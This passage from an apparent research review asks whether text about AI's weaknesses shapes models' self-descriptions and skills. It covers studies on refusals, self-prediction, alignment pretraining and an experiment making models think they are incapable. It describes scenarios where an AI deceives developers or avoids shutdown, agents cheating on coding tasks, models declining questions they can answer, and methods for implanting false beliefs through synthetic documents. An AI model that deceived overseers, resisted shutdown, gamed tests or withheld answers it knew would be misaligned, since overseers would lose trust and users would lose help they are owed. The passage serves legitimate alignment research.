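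von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, drew a finer distinction. They collected 8,650 examples of refusals from public datasets of instructions and chats, and sorted them into 16 categories. Some refusals say that the model should not do something, for example because it would be illegal. Others say that it cannot. Among the "cannot" refusals, a "modalities" category covers missing inputs and outputs, as when a text-only model declines to make an image. A separate "skills" category covers tasks beyond the model's ability, such as a calculation that is too complex for it. The researchers built these categories partly from the refusals themselves, so public post-training data probably does teach some models to disclaim skills.

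The labels record why a model appeared to refuse, so they don't show whether it could have done the task. The reason was often unclear. When four people independently labelled 501 of the examples, they all chose the same single category in only 27% of cases, partly because many refusals gave no explicit reason. The researchers had deliberately picked unusual examples, so typical refusals may be clearer. Still, a model trained on vague refusals could learn to decline without learning which tasks it is supposed to be bad at.

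More than half of the refusals came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and earlier chatbots. Another 884 came from ShareGPT, where users posted their conversations with ChatGPT. Fine-tuning a stronger model on conversations like these may teach it older models' disclaimers about themselves, even if its pretraining text is up to date. Leading AI companies mostly keep their post-training data private, so outsiders can't check how many old disclaimers remain in it.

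Disclaimers about skills are easier to check than disclaimers about feelings. Šekrst points out that a person comparing two answers can't see whether the model has feelings, so training on those comparisons rewards whichever answer people prefer. With arithmetic, developers can run the model on a problem and reward "I can't do this" only when the model usually fails. A disclaimer trained that way would contain information about the model's own abilities. One copied from another model's conversations would be right only by luck or because both models share the weakness.

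### Does a model describe itself or AI in general?

If models learn about themselves mostly from text about AI, their self-descriptions should apply equally well to other models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine models from six labs, running three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They first measured the models' behavior on nine tests, including tests of lying, cheating, giving in to pressure and answering academic questions. Each test had many conditions. The test of giving in to pressure, for example, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, with each academic subject as a separate condition.

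The researchers then asked each model to predict its rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. The average correlation for models' predictions about themselves was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions.

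With the exact test questions in view, answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted a model's behavior with a correlation of 0.28, no worse than answers about the model itself. The average of what other models predicted about themselves did better, at 0.35. Each model's answers also fitted other models' behavior almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar then gave models part of their own measured record, which raised the correlation to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, reached 0.28.

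This supports one step of the hypothesis. Suppose that a model's estimate of its own success on task i is roughly

sᵢ = gᵢ + b,

where gᵢ is its estimate for AI in general and b is a constant adjustment for itself. Text claiming that AI is bad at counting would lower gᵢ for counting tasks, and sᵢ would fall with it. The model would not need to read anything about itself in particular. The equation is a simplification, because in the study the two questions sometimes ranked conditions differently.

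Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learned their shared picture of AI from text about AI assistants, but their study did not vary that text. The models might instead agree because labs use similar post-training data, or because they all respond to the same clues in the test questions. To test the suggestion, researchers would need to change the text about AI in the pretraining data and keep everything else fixed.

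The one test of academic ability, which used subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, supports the hypothesis less. Models given only a description predicted which subjects they would do well in, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with their scores. Their predictions about AI in general did little better, at 0.10. The average of other models' scores had a correlation of 0.83 with a model's own. So the models found the same subjects hard but had little idea which ones. If they had learned a detailed theory of AI's strengths from text, they should have predicted better. But people often write that AI can't count and rarely compare its ability across academic subjects, so models may have firmer views about counting.

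The models' scores were so similar that this test also had little ability to detect self-knowledge. The researchers estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation in a model's scores was specific to that model.

### A flattering adjustment

Blandfort and Pawar also found that, on the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI in general. The gap was 9 points when the models could see the exact questions. On the academic test, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised its predicted scores, so b in the equation above is positive for ability.

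That result counts against a version of the hypothesis in which models are especially pessimistic about themselves. If post-training had mainly taught models to be modest about their skills, they should have predicted lower scores for themselves than for other AI agents. The result also matches the running-time estimates, in which coding agents expected "a frontier AI agent" to be slightly slower than themselves. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

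A model can rate itself above other AI and still underrate itself. Suppose a model would solve 80% of a set of counting problems. If it predicts that AI agents in general would solve 50% and adds 10 points for itself, its prediction of 60% is 20 points too low. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to compare models' predictions with their actual scores on skills that people often say AI lacks.

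### What could a model learn from its own states?

Models appear to have some access to their internal states. Šekrst describes a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a running model and checked whether the model's report about itself changed to match. Anthropic's Opus models detected the concept about 20% of the time under favorable conditions and almost never reported one that wasn't there. Since Lindsey changed the internal state directly, the reports can't have come only from remembered text.

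But knowing about a momentary state is different from knowing about an ability. An ability is a success rate over many attempts, most of which the model doesn't remember. Blandfort and Pawar argue that such a tendency exists only in how the model responds across many situations and is not represented in any single run of the network. A model given a particular sum might detect signs that it is unsure of the answer. It has no such signs to go on when asked "Are you good at arithmetic?", so it has more reason to fall back on what people write about AI. This is another reason to expect discouraging text to affect general statements about skills more than estimates for specific tasks.

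### Text describes earlier models

Because pretraining text describes earlier models, a picture of AI drawn from it lags behind current ability. How far behind depends on how fast abilities rise and how much old text remains. If A(t) is the success rate of AI on some task in year t, and v(t) is the amount of text written about it that year, the average success rate described in the text is

Σ v(t) · A(t) / Σ v(t).

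Suppose that AI solved 10% of a set of problems in 2024, 30% in 2025 and 80% in 2026. With equal amounts of text from each year, the average success rate is 40%. If the amount of text doubles every year, it is 56%. Both figures are well below the 2026 rate, and a model released in 2027 would probably do better than 80%.

A model could use the dates in its training data to identify the trend of improvement and predict that it will outperform its predecessors, rather than simply average what it has learned. This requires a rough estimate of how new it is, and the newest models in Variengien's quick experiments could not name their own version without help. Training a model on records of its own behavior doesn't fully prevent outdated self-descriptions either. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models this way, the training changed their behavior, so the models were partly describing how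 they had behaved before.

A correct statement about AI limits can go out of date within months. When the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that frontier models scored under 1%, while humans could solve every environment. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A model whose pretraining text ended in spring 2026 could have learned that the best AI systems fail almost all of this test, yet been able to pass most of it. The scores alone don't show whether Astra expected to fail.

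### A limit that has lasted

Some discouraging claims stay true for longer. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count, without tools, the identical items in rows such as "a, a, a, a". The rows began with one item and grew longer. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gave the exact answer more often than not. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96.

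Median capacity rose only 1.6-fold between the oldest and newest groups of models, while the amount of text that models can take in at once grew about 80-fold. Across 77 models tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, the median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model produced 224 times as many tokens when reasoning. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes help only when a model can tie them to a place in the text. A model that writes "40 so far" partway through a row of identical letters has no way to find its place again. When the task was to track objects as they swapped places, the text described each swap, and reasoning raised performance several-fold in most models.

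Dai and Fan also looked inside six open models, which process text through a series of layers. A simple readout of an early layer kept rising with the true count past the point where a model stopped counting correctly, while the readout of the last layer fell. Some information about the count was therefore present but did not reach the answer. A model could similarly contain information about its own abilities but fail to report it.

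Whether "AI can't count" is true therefore depends on the task. Without tools, no model in the study could count a row of 1,000 identical letters, but most could count a row of 20. A model that can run code should be able to count a row of almost any length. These results don't apply directly to counting letters in words, because mixed sequences were harder. When the six open models had to answer immediately, they counted a target item among others correctly only 10 to 48% of the time, even though they easily handled the same counts in rows of identical items.

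People can drop these conditions when they summarize a result. Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), an earlier version of the study, includes the sentence "all LLMs are incapable of basic counting". A model could generalize too broadly from that sentence, as with the Language Log title.

Counting capacity would also be a good test of where self-descriptions come from. It varies about a hundredfold between models, so no general statement about how far AI can count is accurate for all of them. Researchers could ask each model for the longest row it can count and compare the answer with its measured capacity. Models that rely on a shared picture of AI would give similar answers whatever their capacity, while models with some knowledge of their own abilities would give higher answers when their capacity was higher. The question would have to specify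 the format, because Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

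## Can text about AI systems change how a model trained on it behaves?

Training text about AI affects a model's performance only if the model acts on it later without a reminder in the prompt. Researchers call this "out-of-context reasoning". Experiments have shown that models do this with descriptions of how AI systems behave, but it is still unclear whether they do it with descriptions of what AI systems can't do.

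### Acting on a description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, gave an early and clear demonstration. They invented seven chatbots and wrote a one-line description of each. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark answers the name of a country with its international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on these descriptions without any examples of the chatbots' replies. Then they gave the model a question addressed to one of the chatbots and checked whether its reply matched the description.

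After training on 300 identical copies of each chatbot's description, the model behaved as described in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. With 300 paraphrases instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the rate rose to 17%. It reached 37% when the training data also showed three other chatbots following their own descriptions. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, though they didn't reliably behave as described.

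People describe AI's failures in many wordings, so pretraining data has the variety this experiment required. But a model must also connect these descriptions with the fact that it is itself a language model. Berglund and colleagues tested a similar combination by identifying a chatbot only by another fact about it, such as the company that made it. The best model then behaved as described in only 9% of tests. These early models had no assistant training, and current ones are probably better at combining facts.

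One of the seven chatbots, Albatross, answers questions incorrectly, which is the closest any of them comes to incompetence. GPT-3 almost never imitated Albatross, even in the setup with the most help, although it imitated the calling-code chatbot about 60% of the time. It almost never imitated the German-speaking chatbot in that setup either, so the failure wasn't specific to wrong answers. Answering incorrectly also isn't the same as being unable to answer correctly, since a chatbot may need to know the right answer to always avoid it.

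Texts about AI also contradict each other, and models can learn which sources to trust. In another experiment, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots, and for 40 of them the training data indicated which outlet was right. When one outlet was right 75% of the time, the model repeated its description for 92% of the remaining chatbots. A model that learned from many transcripts of AI counting correctly might likewise discount articles claiming that AI can't count. But this experiment only tested which description the model repeated. Early attempts to test whether it would act on the more reliable one were inconclusive.

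The last experiment offers the most suggestive evidence about skills. It used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model, to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German, but the prompt was in English and didn't mention German. Models that had learned the description of Pangolin soon tried German, and after 500 training steps they used it 88% of the time. Models trained without that description never discovered the larger reward.

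The description changed what the model tried, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model tries. Text saying that models can't do a task could do harm in the same way. If a model expects to fail at counting a word's letters by spelling it out, it may rarely try this method, so training will have few successes to reward. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Adding and removing text about AI

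*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, a post by Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner, is about AI learning bad goals from text. A commenter objected that a sufficiently capable AI would discover deception by itself. Turner replied that his concern was whether text saying "AI deceives" makes a model more likely to deceive, not whether the model knows about deception. He also wanted researchers to test the idea by mixing such text into pretraining data, because earlier evidence came from fine-tuning models on it after pretraining. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as saying the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

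*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Each was pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer documents in a stage called midtraining. One model received unfiltered text. For another, the researchers removed most documents about AI and repeated some of the remaining documents to fill the gap. The other two received the unfiltered text plus generated documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of their training tokens. One model's generated documents described AI systems that behaved badly, and the other's described AI systems that behaved well.

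The researchers then put each model in the role of an AI and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They had generated 2,671 of the scenarios from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and had written about 2,800 documents of each type for each of those scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so these scenarios tested whether the effects carried over to new situations.

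The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the last column, the researchers gave all four models the same post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Article scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad behavior added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
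| Good behavior added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Documents about good behavior had a large effect that carried over to the textbook scenarios and lasted through post-training. The effect of documents about bad behavior was small and didn't carry over. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

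Timing also mattered. When the researchers added the documents about bad behavior only in an extra billion tokens at the end of base training, the share of misaligned choices rose to 74%. After post-training it was still 43%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Negative claims about AI skills might likewise have more influence if a model learns them late.

The drop from 45% to 31% is the most relevant result here, because it concerns text that people actually wrote. But the unfiltered model was also the most likely to choose an option because of its position. The researchers presented every scenario in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Position bias may account for part of the unfiltered model's higher score. The filter also removed text other than AI discourse, so exposure to that discourse was not the only difference between the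 two models.

The effects were fairly narrow. The added documents hardly changed the models' scores on a standard personality test. Stories with admirable AI characters were also much less effective than the documents written for specific scenarios. If claims about skills work the same way, articles saying that AI can't count letters might affect letter counting without making the model less confident in general.

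### Did removing text about AI improve the models' skills?

Tice and colleagues also tested their post-trained models on seven capability benchmarks, to check that differences in ability did not explain the main results. These scores are an indirect test of whether text about AI's weaknesses lowers performance. If it does, a model that has seen little of it should do better, especially at arithmetic and spelling.

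The filtered model did not do better than the unfiltered model on any of the seven benchmarks. Both scored 35% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On CUTE, which tests knowledge of the letters in words, the filtered model scored 28% and the unfiltered model 33%. Across all seven benchmarks, the filtered model averaged 48% and the unfiltered model 49%.

The lower CUTE score doesn't show that text about AI helps with spelling. Each condition had only one training run, and scores can vary between runs for unrelated reasons. Across all 11 model variants, CUTE scores ranged from 26% to 33%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If single runs varied by that much, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of about 3 points (2.1 × √2), so a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

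The filter also removed much more than statements about AI's abilities. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including any that mentioned OpenAI or contained terms such as "transformer". The list of terms mainly matched documents about science, software, biology, the military and government. If losing this material lowered the filtered model's scores by 3 points and losing the discouraging claims raised them by 2, the scores would show only the net loss of 1 point.

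Post-training may also have brought back some of what the filter removed. Both models trained on the same 2.15 million example conversations, including about 300,000 from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Since example conversations can be a major source of disclaimers, the filtered model may have learned to doubt its abilities at this stage. Both models also saw ten worked examples before each GSM8K problem and five before each CUTE question. Seeing several correct answers in a row could lead a model to keep answering correctly even if it would otherwise predict that an AI would fail.

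These results make it unlikely that ordinary AI discourse greatly reduces the measured skills of small models, though an effect of a few points is still possible. They provide no evidence about whether the filtered model would have rated itself higher or declined fewer tasks.

### Do the effects survive reinforcement learning?

The post-training in that experiment didn't include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which leading companies use heavily. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, added this stage. Researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Using 230,000 of the documents from Tice and colleagues, they trained one copy on documents about good behavior and another on documents about bad behavior, while a third copy received neither. All three then went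 through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and related questions, without any safety training.

On the original scenarios, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On seven more varied tests of chat behavior, the model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad examples usually scored about the same. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither, so the documents may have worked by drawing attention to alignment as a topic, whether they described good or bad behavior. On tests where models acted as agents, such as attempting coding problems that could only be solved by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

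The experiment used only about 340 million tokens of documents and added them after pretraining, so more documents or earlier exposure might have more lasting effects. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers pretraining a minor influence on a model's alignment compared with post-training.

Reinforcement learning may correct skills even more easily than motives. OpenAI's reasoning training did not directly reward good behavior, but it rewarded correct mathematics. A model that believed it was bad at mathematics would still earn a reward for each correct answer, so training would push it toward solving problems regardless of what it had learned about AI. Discouraging text is more likely to have lasting effects on skills that training doesn't reward, such as those that are hard to grade. The three models scored about the same on tests of science and competitive programming, but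 their documents described how AI behaves, not how capable it is.

Text about AI can still affect agents when later training builds on it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents discussing the written specification of how they should behave, and then on examples of good behavior. This substantially reduced misaligned behavior in agents. Two models trained on the same examples could also learn different values if their specifications differed. The documents seem to have influenced what the models learned from the examples. Similarly, when a model is trained on examples of an assistant declining a calculation, discouraging text about AI could affect whether it learns that the calculation was too long or that assistants can't do arithmetic.

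### How firmly does a model hold an implanted claim?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document finetuning to teach models 24 false claims, one at a time, and tested how well the claims held up. One claim was that cooks usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, and a language model turned it into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. Then they trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model, to predict the text.

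The researchers then tested whether the model used the claim without being reminded of it. For example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how quickly hot ovens wear out. They also challenged the claim by warning the model that its training had included something false, or by having a second model argue against it over four turns. Finally, they checked whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for facts it had learned normally.

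Most of the claims passed most of these tests. Most of the exceptions contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. This resembles a model that says it can't count and then counts correctly, since both models contradict themselves depending on the format of the request.

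Putting the same false claims in a model's prompt worked less well than training on them. The model often used the claims in tasks but abandoned them under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar weakness even in a model specially trained to accept facts from its prompt. Experiments that only tell a model it is weak may therefore underestimate the effect of training on the same claim.

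The claim that language models are bad at arithmetic is more plausible than the claim about gravity. It was true of earlier models and fits much existing text, so documents could probably implant it fairly easily. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers can't assume a model really holds an implanted belief, because it may be playing a role or may act on the belief only in some contexts. The same concern applies to beliefs about skills, since a model that says it can't add could just be playing an assistant that can't.

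### Would "you cannot add" survive a test?

A model can't check the usual baking temperature for cakes during a conversation, but it can check whether it can add. Suppose a model thinks there is a 5% chance that it is good at addition, meaning that it gets 95% of sums right, and a 95% chance that it is bad and gets only 20% right. If it reasons correctly about the evidence, n correct answers in a row change the odds that it is good to

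(0.05 / 0.95) · (0.95 / 0.20)ⁿ.

One correct answer raises the probability that the model is good at addition from 5% to 20%. Two raise it to 54%, and three to 85%. A model that wrongly believes it is bad at addition should therefore lose that belief quickly if it attempts a few sums and can tell that its answers are right.

The belief is harder to correct if the model can't reliably check its work. Suppose its check accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. An answer would then pass 97.5% of the time if the model is good at addition and 60% if it is bad. The model would need seven passes in a row, instead of two, before it thought it was probably good. The model may have no useful way to check a claim like "AI can't produce original ideas".

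The model also has to try, because it gets no evidence if it refuses every sum. And unless it has some form of memory, it loses whatever it learns in one conversation and starts the next at 5% again.

Reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems would have a more lasting effect, but it might not correct what the model says about itself. It rewards only correct answers to the problems, so the model could learn to add well and still say it can't. If training data falsely says that a model lacks a skill it can easily test, the model is therefore more likely to repeat the claim than to perform worse. Such claims are more likely to affect performance on tasks that the model rarely tries, can't check, or must work on for a long time before having any success.

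### The missing experiment

Tice and colleagues varied text about AI's behavior, not its skills. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would need two sets of training documents that differ only in their claims about one skill.

The skill should ideally be an invented one, such as rearranging symbols by a made-up rule, because models already know what people say about letter counting. Researchers could teach a base model two such skills, A and B, until it solves about 60% of the problems in each. They could then train copies of it on one of three sets of documents:

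- AI systems are bad at A and good at B.
- AI systems are good at A and bad at B.
- AI systems use A and B, with no claim about how well.

The documents should have the same length, style and number of mentions of each skill. They must not contain worked problems, right or wrong. Articles about AI's failures often quote the failed answers, and a model trained on many wrong letter counts may learn the wrong counts themselves. It would then score lower without having formed any belief about its ability. For a similar reason, Berglund and colleagues checked by hand that none of their paraphrases showed a chatbot performing its task.

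Skill B serves as the control for skill A. If training on any extra documents makes a model slightly worse at everything, both scores will fall. The effect of the discouraging claim on A is therefore

(A after discouraging text − A after neutral text) − (B after discouraging text − B after neutral text),

where "discouraging" refers to claims about A. If A falls from 60% to 52% and B from 60% to 57%, the estimated effect is −5 points. But in the first set of documents B also receives praise, so a gap could arise because the praise raised B. A fourth set that criticizes A and makes no claim about B would separate these explanations. Repeating the comparison with the roles of A and B reversed would show whether one skill is simply easier to disrupt.

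The models should then predict their success rate on each skill in general and on specific problems. Next, they should choose which problems to attempt, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for wrong ones, while researchers record how long the models work on each. Finally, they should attempt every problem, including the ones they declined. If accuracy falls even then, a short round of training on a few correct examples could show whether the model still has the skill. Researchers should give the same training to the model trained on neutral documents, since the examples might improve any model.

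| Result for the criticized skill | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the predictions fall | The text changed what the model says about itself |
| The model attempts fewer problems but is just as accurate when it must try | The text made it less willing to try |
| Accuracy falls even when it must try, but a few examples restore it | The model has the skill but does not use it fully |
| Accuracy falls and a few examples do not restore it | The training may have damaged the skill itself |

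The experiment would need several training runs for each set of documents. If scores vary between runs by about 2 points, as the CUTE scores did, five runs per condition would give a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference between two conditions. That would be enough to detect an effect of around 3 points. Comparing the change in A with the change in B could need more runs, depending on how closely the two scores vary together.

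The cost should be manageable. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from scratch. Their strongest effects on base models came from documents added in a final billion tokens of training, and repeating only that stage would be far cheaper.

Researchers could then test whether the effects last by giving each model reinforcement learning that rewards skill A, and a copy of it reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks. If a model regains its accuracy only when training rewards A, it needed direct practice to overcome the text. If it recovers in both cases, ordinary reasoning training may already be enough to undo the harm. Finally, repeating the experiment with letter counting would show whether the results hold for a skill that people online have for years called impossible for models.

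## What happens when a model is trained to think it is incapable?

A model trained to react to everyday events the way an incapable person would becomes more likely to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer. Yuqi Wu and colleagues found this in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, published in October 2026. Their study is the closest anyone has come to the missing experiment, although none of its training text is about AI.

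### Six beliefs and 343 short reactions

Wu and colleagues based their design on the work of Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist who developed cognitive behavioural therapy. In Beck's account, a few core beliefs about the self shape what people notice, how they explain and react to events, and whether they try. The researchers chose three negative beliefs (that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their opposites (worthy, lovable and capable).

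They collected 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, and paired them with questions like "What went through your mind?" For each pairing, GPT-4o wrote one brief first-person reply reflecting each belief and one neutral reply. In an invented example, a person who feels incapable might think, "I can't even get a simple trip right." The process produced about 343 replies per belief. The replies rarely stated the belief outright, and words naming it appeared in at most 1.2% of them.

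The researchers trained a separate low-rank adapter on each set of replies. An adapter is a small addition to a model whose original numbers stay fixed. If W is one of the model's large tables of numbers, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A,

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α sets the strength of the addition. Training changes only B and A. Here r was 16 and α was 32. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Because the adapters attach to the same underlying model, any difference between an "incapable" and a "capable" version comes from the replies. The study covered ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

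To check whether a model had learned more than a way of talking, clinicians wrote an inventory of 96 new situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. The researchers didn't ask the model to write anything. They calculated how likely it was to produce each reply r,

score(r) = (1/|r|) Σₜ log p(rₜ | situation, earlier words of r),

where |r| is the reply's length in tokens, and counted the highest-scoring reply as its choice. Dividing by the length keeps long replies from losing just because they are long.

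The training replies contained only immediate thoughts, but the inventory also covered things such as what the person would do, what they would remember and why the event had happened. With six options, the models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average across five such kinds of question before training. Afterwards they chose the trained belief 31 to 41% of the time. So the belief spread well beyond the training material, but the models still chose a different one in most situations.

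Several controls make simpler explanations less likely. Adapters trained on the neutral replies did not produce the same shift, so finetuning alone was not the cause. Removing inventory items that resembled the training text hardly changed the result. The shift was also more specific than a general change of mood. For example, when a model trained on a negative belief chose a negative reply, it favored the belief it was trained on over the other two. The exception was "unlovable", since training on it raised choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable".

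### Fewer answers from the same knowledge

For the behavioral tests, the researchers used three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B and one each of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They gave the models 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with "I don't know" as an extra option. As they had predicted, the incapable versions favored this option more than the capable ones did, giving it an average probability 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points higher.

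An incapable model might decline more often because it knows less. To rule this out, the researchers also asked the questions without the "I don't know" option, then compared the two versions of the model on the questions both had answered correctly. The table gives the average probability of "I don't know" on those questions, and accuracy on all 817 questions without the option.

| Training run | "I don't know", incapable | "I don't know", capable | Ratio | Accuracy without the option, incapable | Accuracy without the option, capable |
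|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first | 9.8% | 3.1% | 3.2 | 54.5% | 52.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second | 12.1% | 4.4% | 2.7 | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third | 12.9% | 3.7% | 3.5 | 53.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 | 62.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 | 63.4% | 65.2% |

On these questions, the training changed whether the models gave an answer but left their knowledge about the same. The models weren't simply copying "I don't know" from their training data, since the phrase appeared in only 4 of the 343 incapable replies. It also appeared in 5 of the worthless replies, which had a smaller effect on this task.

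To illustrate how this could affect a test score, suppose two versions of a model each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and get the other 400 wrong whenever they answer them. The capable version declines 4% of the questions it knows and 10% of those it doesn't. The incapable version declines 16% and 30%.

| | Capable version | Incapable version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the option to decline | 576 | 504 |
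| Wrong, with the option to decline | 360 | 280 |
| Declined | 64 | 216 |
| Correct, without the option | 600 | 600 |

On a benchmark that counts correct answers, the version trained to think it is incapable would score 72 points lower than the other version, although it has just as much knowledge. If the benchmark subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the incapable version would score slightly higher, with 224 points to 216. It would also be more accurate on the questions it answered, at 64% to 62%. Whether self-doubt lowers a score therefore depends on how the test scores declined questions, and requiring a model to answer every question can reveal knowledge that is hidden when it declines.

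The effect on written answers could be smaller than in this example, because the researchers measured probabilities instead of having the models write answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and "I don't know" a probability of 15%. It declines this question 15% of the time if it picks an option at random according to these probabilities, but never if it always picks the most likely option.

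The comparison also leaves out the original model, so part of the gap between the two trained versions could come from the capable version having become less willing than the original to say "I don't know".

### Is the effect about competence?

If the incapable models had specifically learned to doubt their competence, training models to believe they are worthless or unlovable should have much less effect on whether they answer. That was roughly true in Llama and Qwen, where the other two pairs of beliefs changed the probability of "I don't know" by at most 3.2 points. But in Gemma, the other pairs produced gaps of 6.2 and 7.4 points, more than half the 11.9-point gap for competence.

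The other measures of effort were less specific to beliefs about ability. When told that their answers to 100 competition mathematics problems were wrong, the incapable versions were 9 to 14 points more likely than the capable ones to stop instead of trying again, but training on worthlessness had almost as large an effect in Llama and Gemma. Every negative belief lowered stated confidence, and training on worthlessness lowered it about as much as training on incapability. Both also made models 9 to 21 points more likely to give up on hard problems. A gloomy persona alone seems to reduce a model's stated confidence and persistence, even without a particular view of its skills.

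The evidence on accuracy is mixed too, and it suggests that a model can keep its factual knowledge while getting worse at questions that involve the self. On 200 ordinary factual questions, the incapable version of Qwen3-8B scored 4 points (eight questions) below the capable one, but on TruthfulQA the incapable version scored 2 points higher. Llama and Gemma showed gaps of 1.5 points or less. On questions about social situations, which the researchers had rewritten in the first person, all three negative beliefs lowered accuracy, and the incapable versions scored 4 to 11 points below the capable ones. A model that has learned to interpret events through a negative belief may misjudge what other people think of it.

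Standard psychological questionnaires were poor at identifying which belief a model had been trained to hold. When models rated themselves on scales for self-esteem, loneliness and self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to cope), their scores moved in a positive or negative direction, but the scale that matched the trained belief usually didn't move the most. A researcher who relied only on self-rated competence could therefore have missed what was distinctive about training a model to think it is incapable.

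### Giving the belief in a prompt

Wu and colleagues also put the beliefs in the prompt instead of training models on them. They used a single sentence, a short description of a person, or that description plus examples. The table compares the one-sentence prompt with training. Each number is the gap in percentage points between the incapable and capable versions.

| Model | "I don't know", trained | "I don't know", one sentence | Giving up on hard problems, trained | Giving up on hard problems, one sentence |
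|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 2.6 | 13.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | 2.2 | 20.9 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.9 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 21.2 |

A single sentence in the prompt made the models much more willing to give up, and on that task it had a larger effect than training in all four models. Training usually had the larger effect on factual questions, especially in Qwen3-8B. This complicates the earlier finding that false claims hold up better when a model learns them in training than when they appear in its prompt. Prompts may make a model openly act helpless when the task invites it, while training also affects tasks that have little to do with the character. These prompts described a person's general view of themselves, which differs from praising or disparaging a model just before a test.

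### How close is this to text about AI?

The models in this study learned to speak as people. Their system prompt (the instructions given before a conversation) read in part, "You are an ordinary person talking with a counselor." When the researchers removed it or told the models they were helpful assistants, the shift on the inventory shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size. So the belief partly carried over to the assistant role, which is how people normally use these models.

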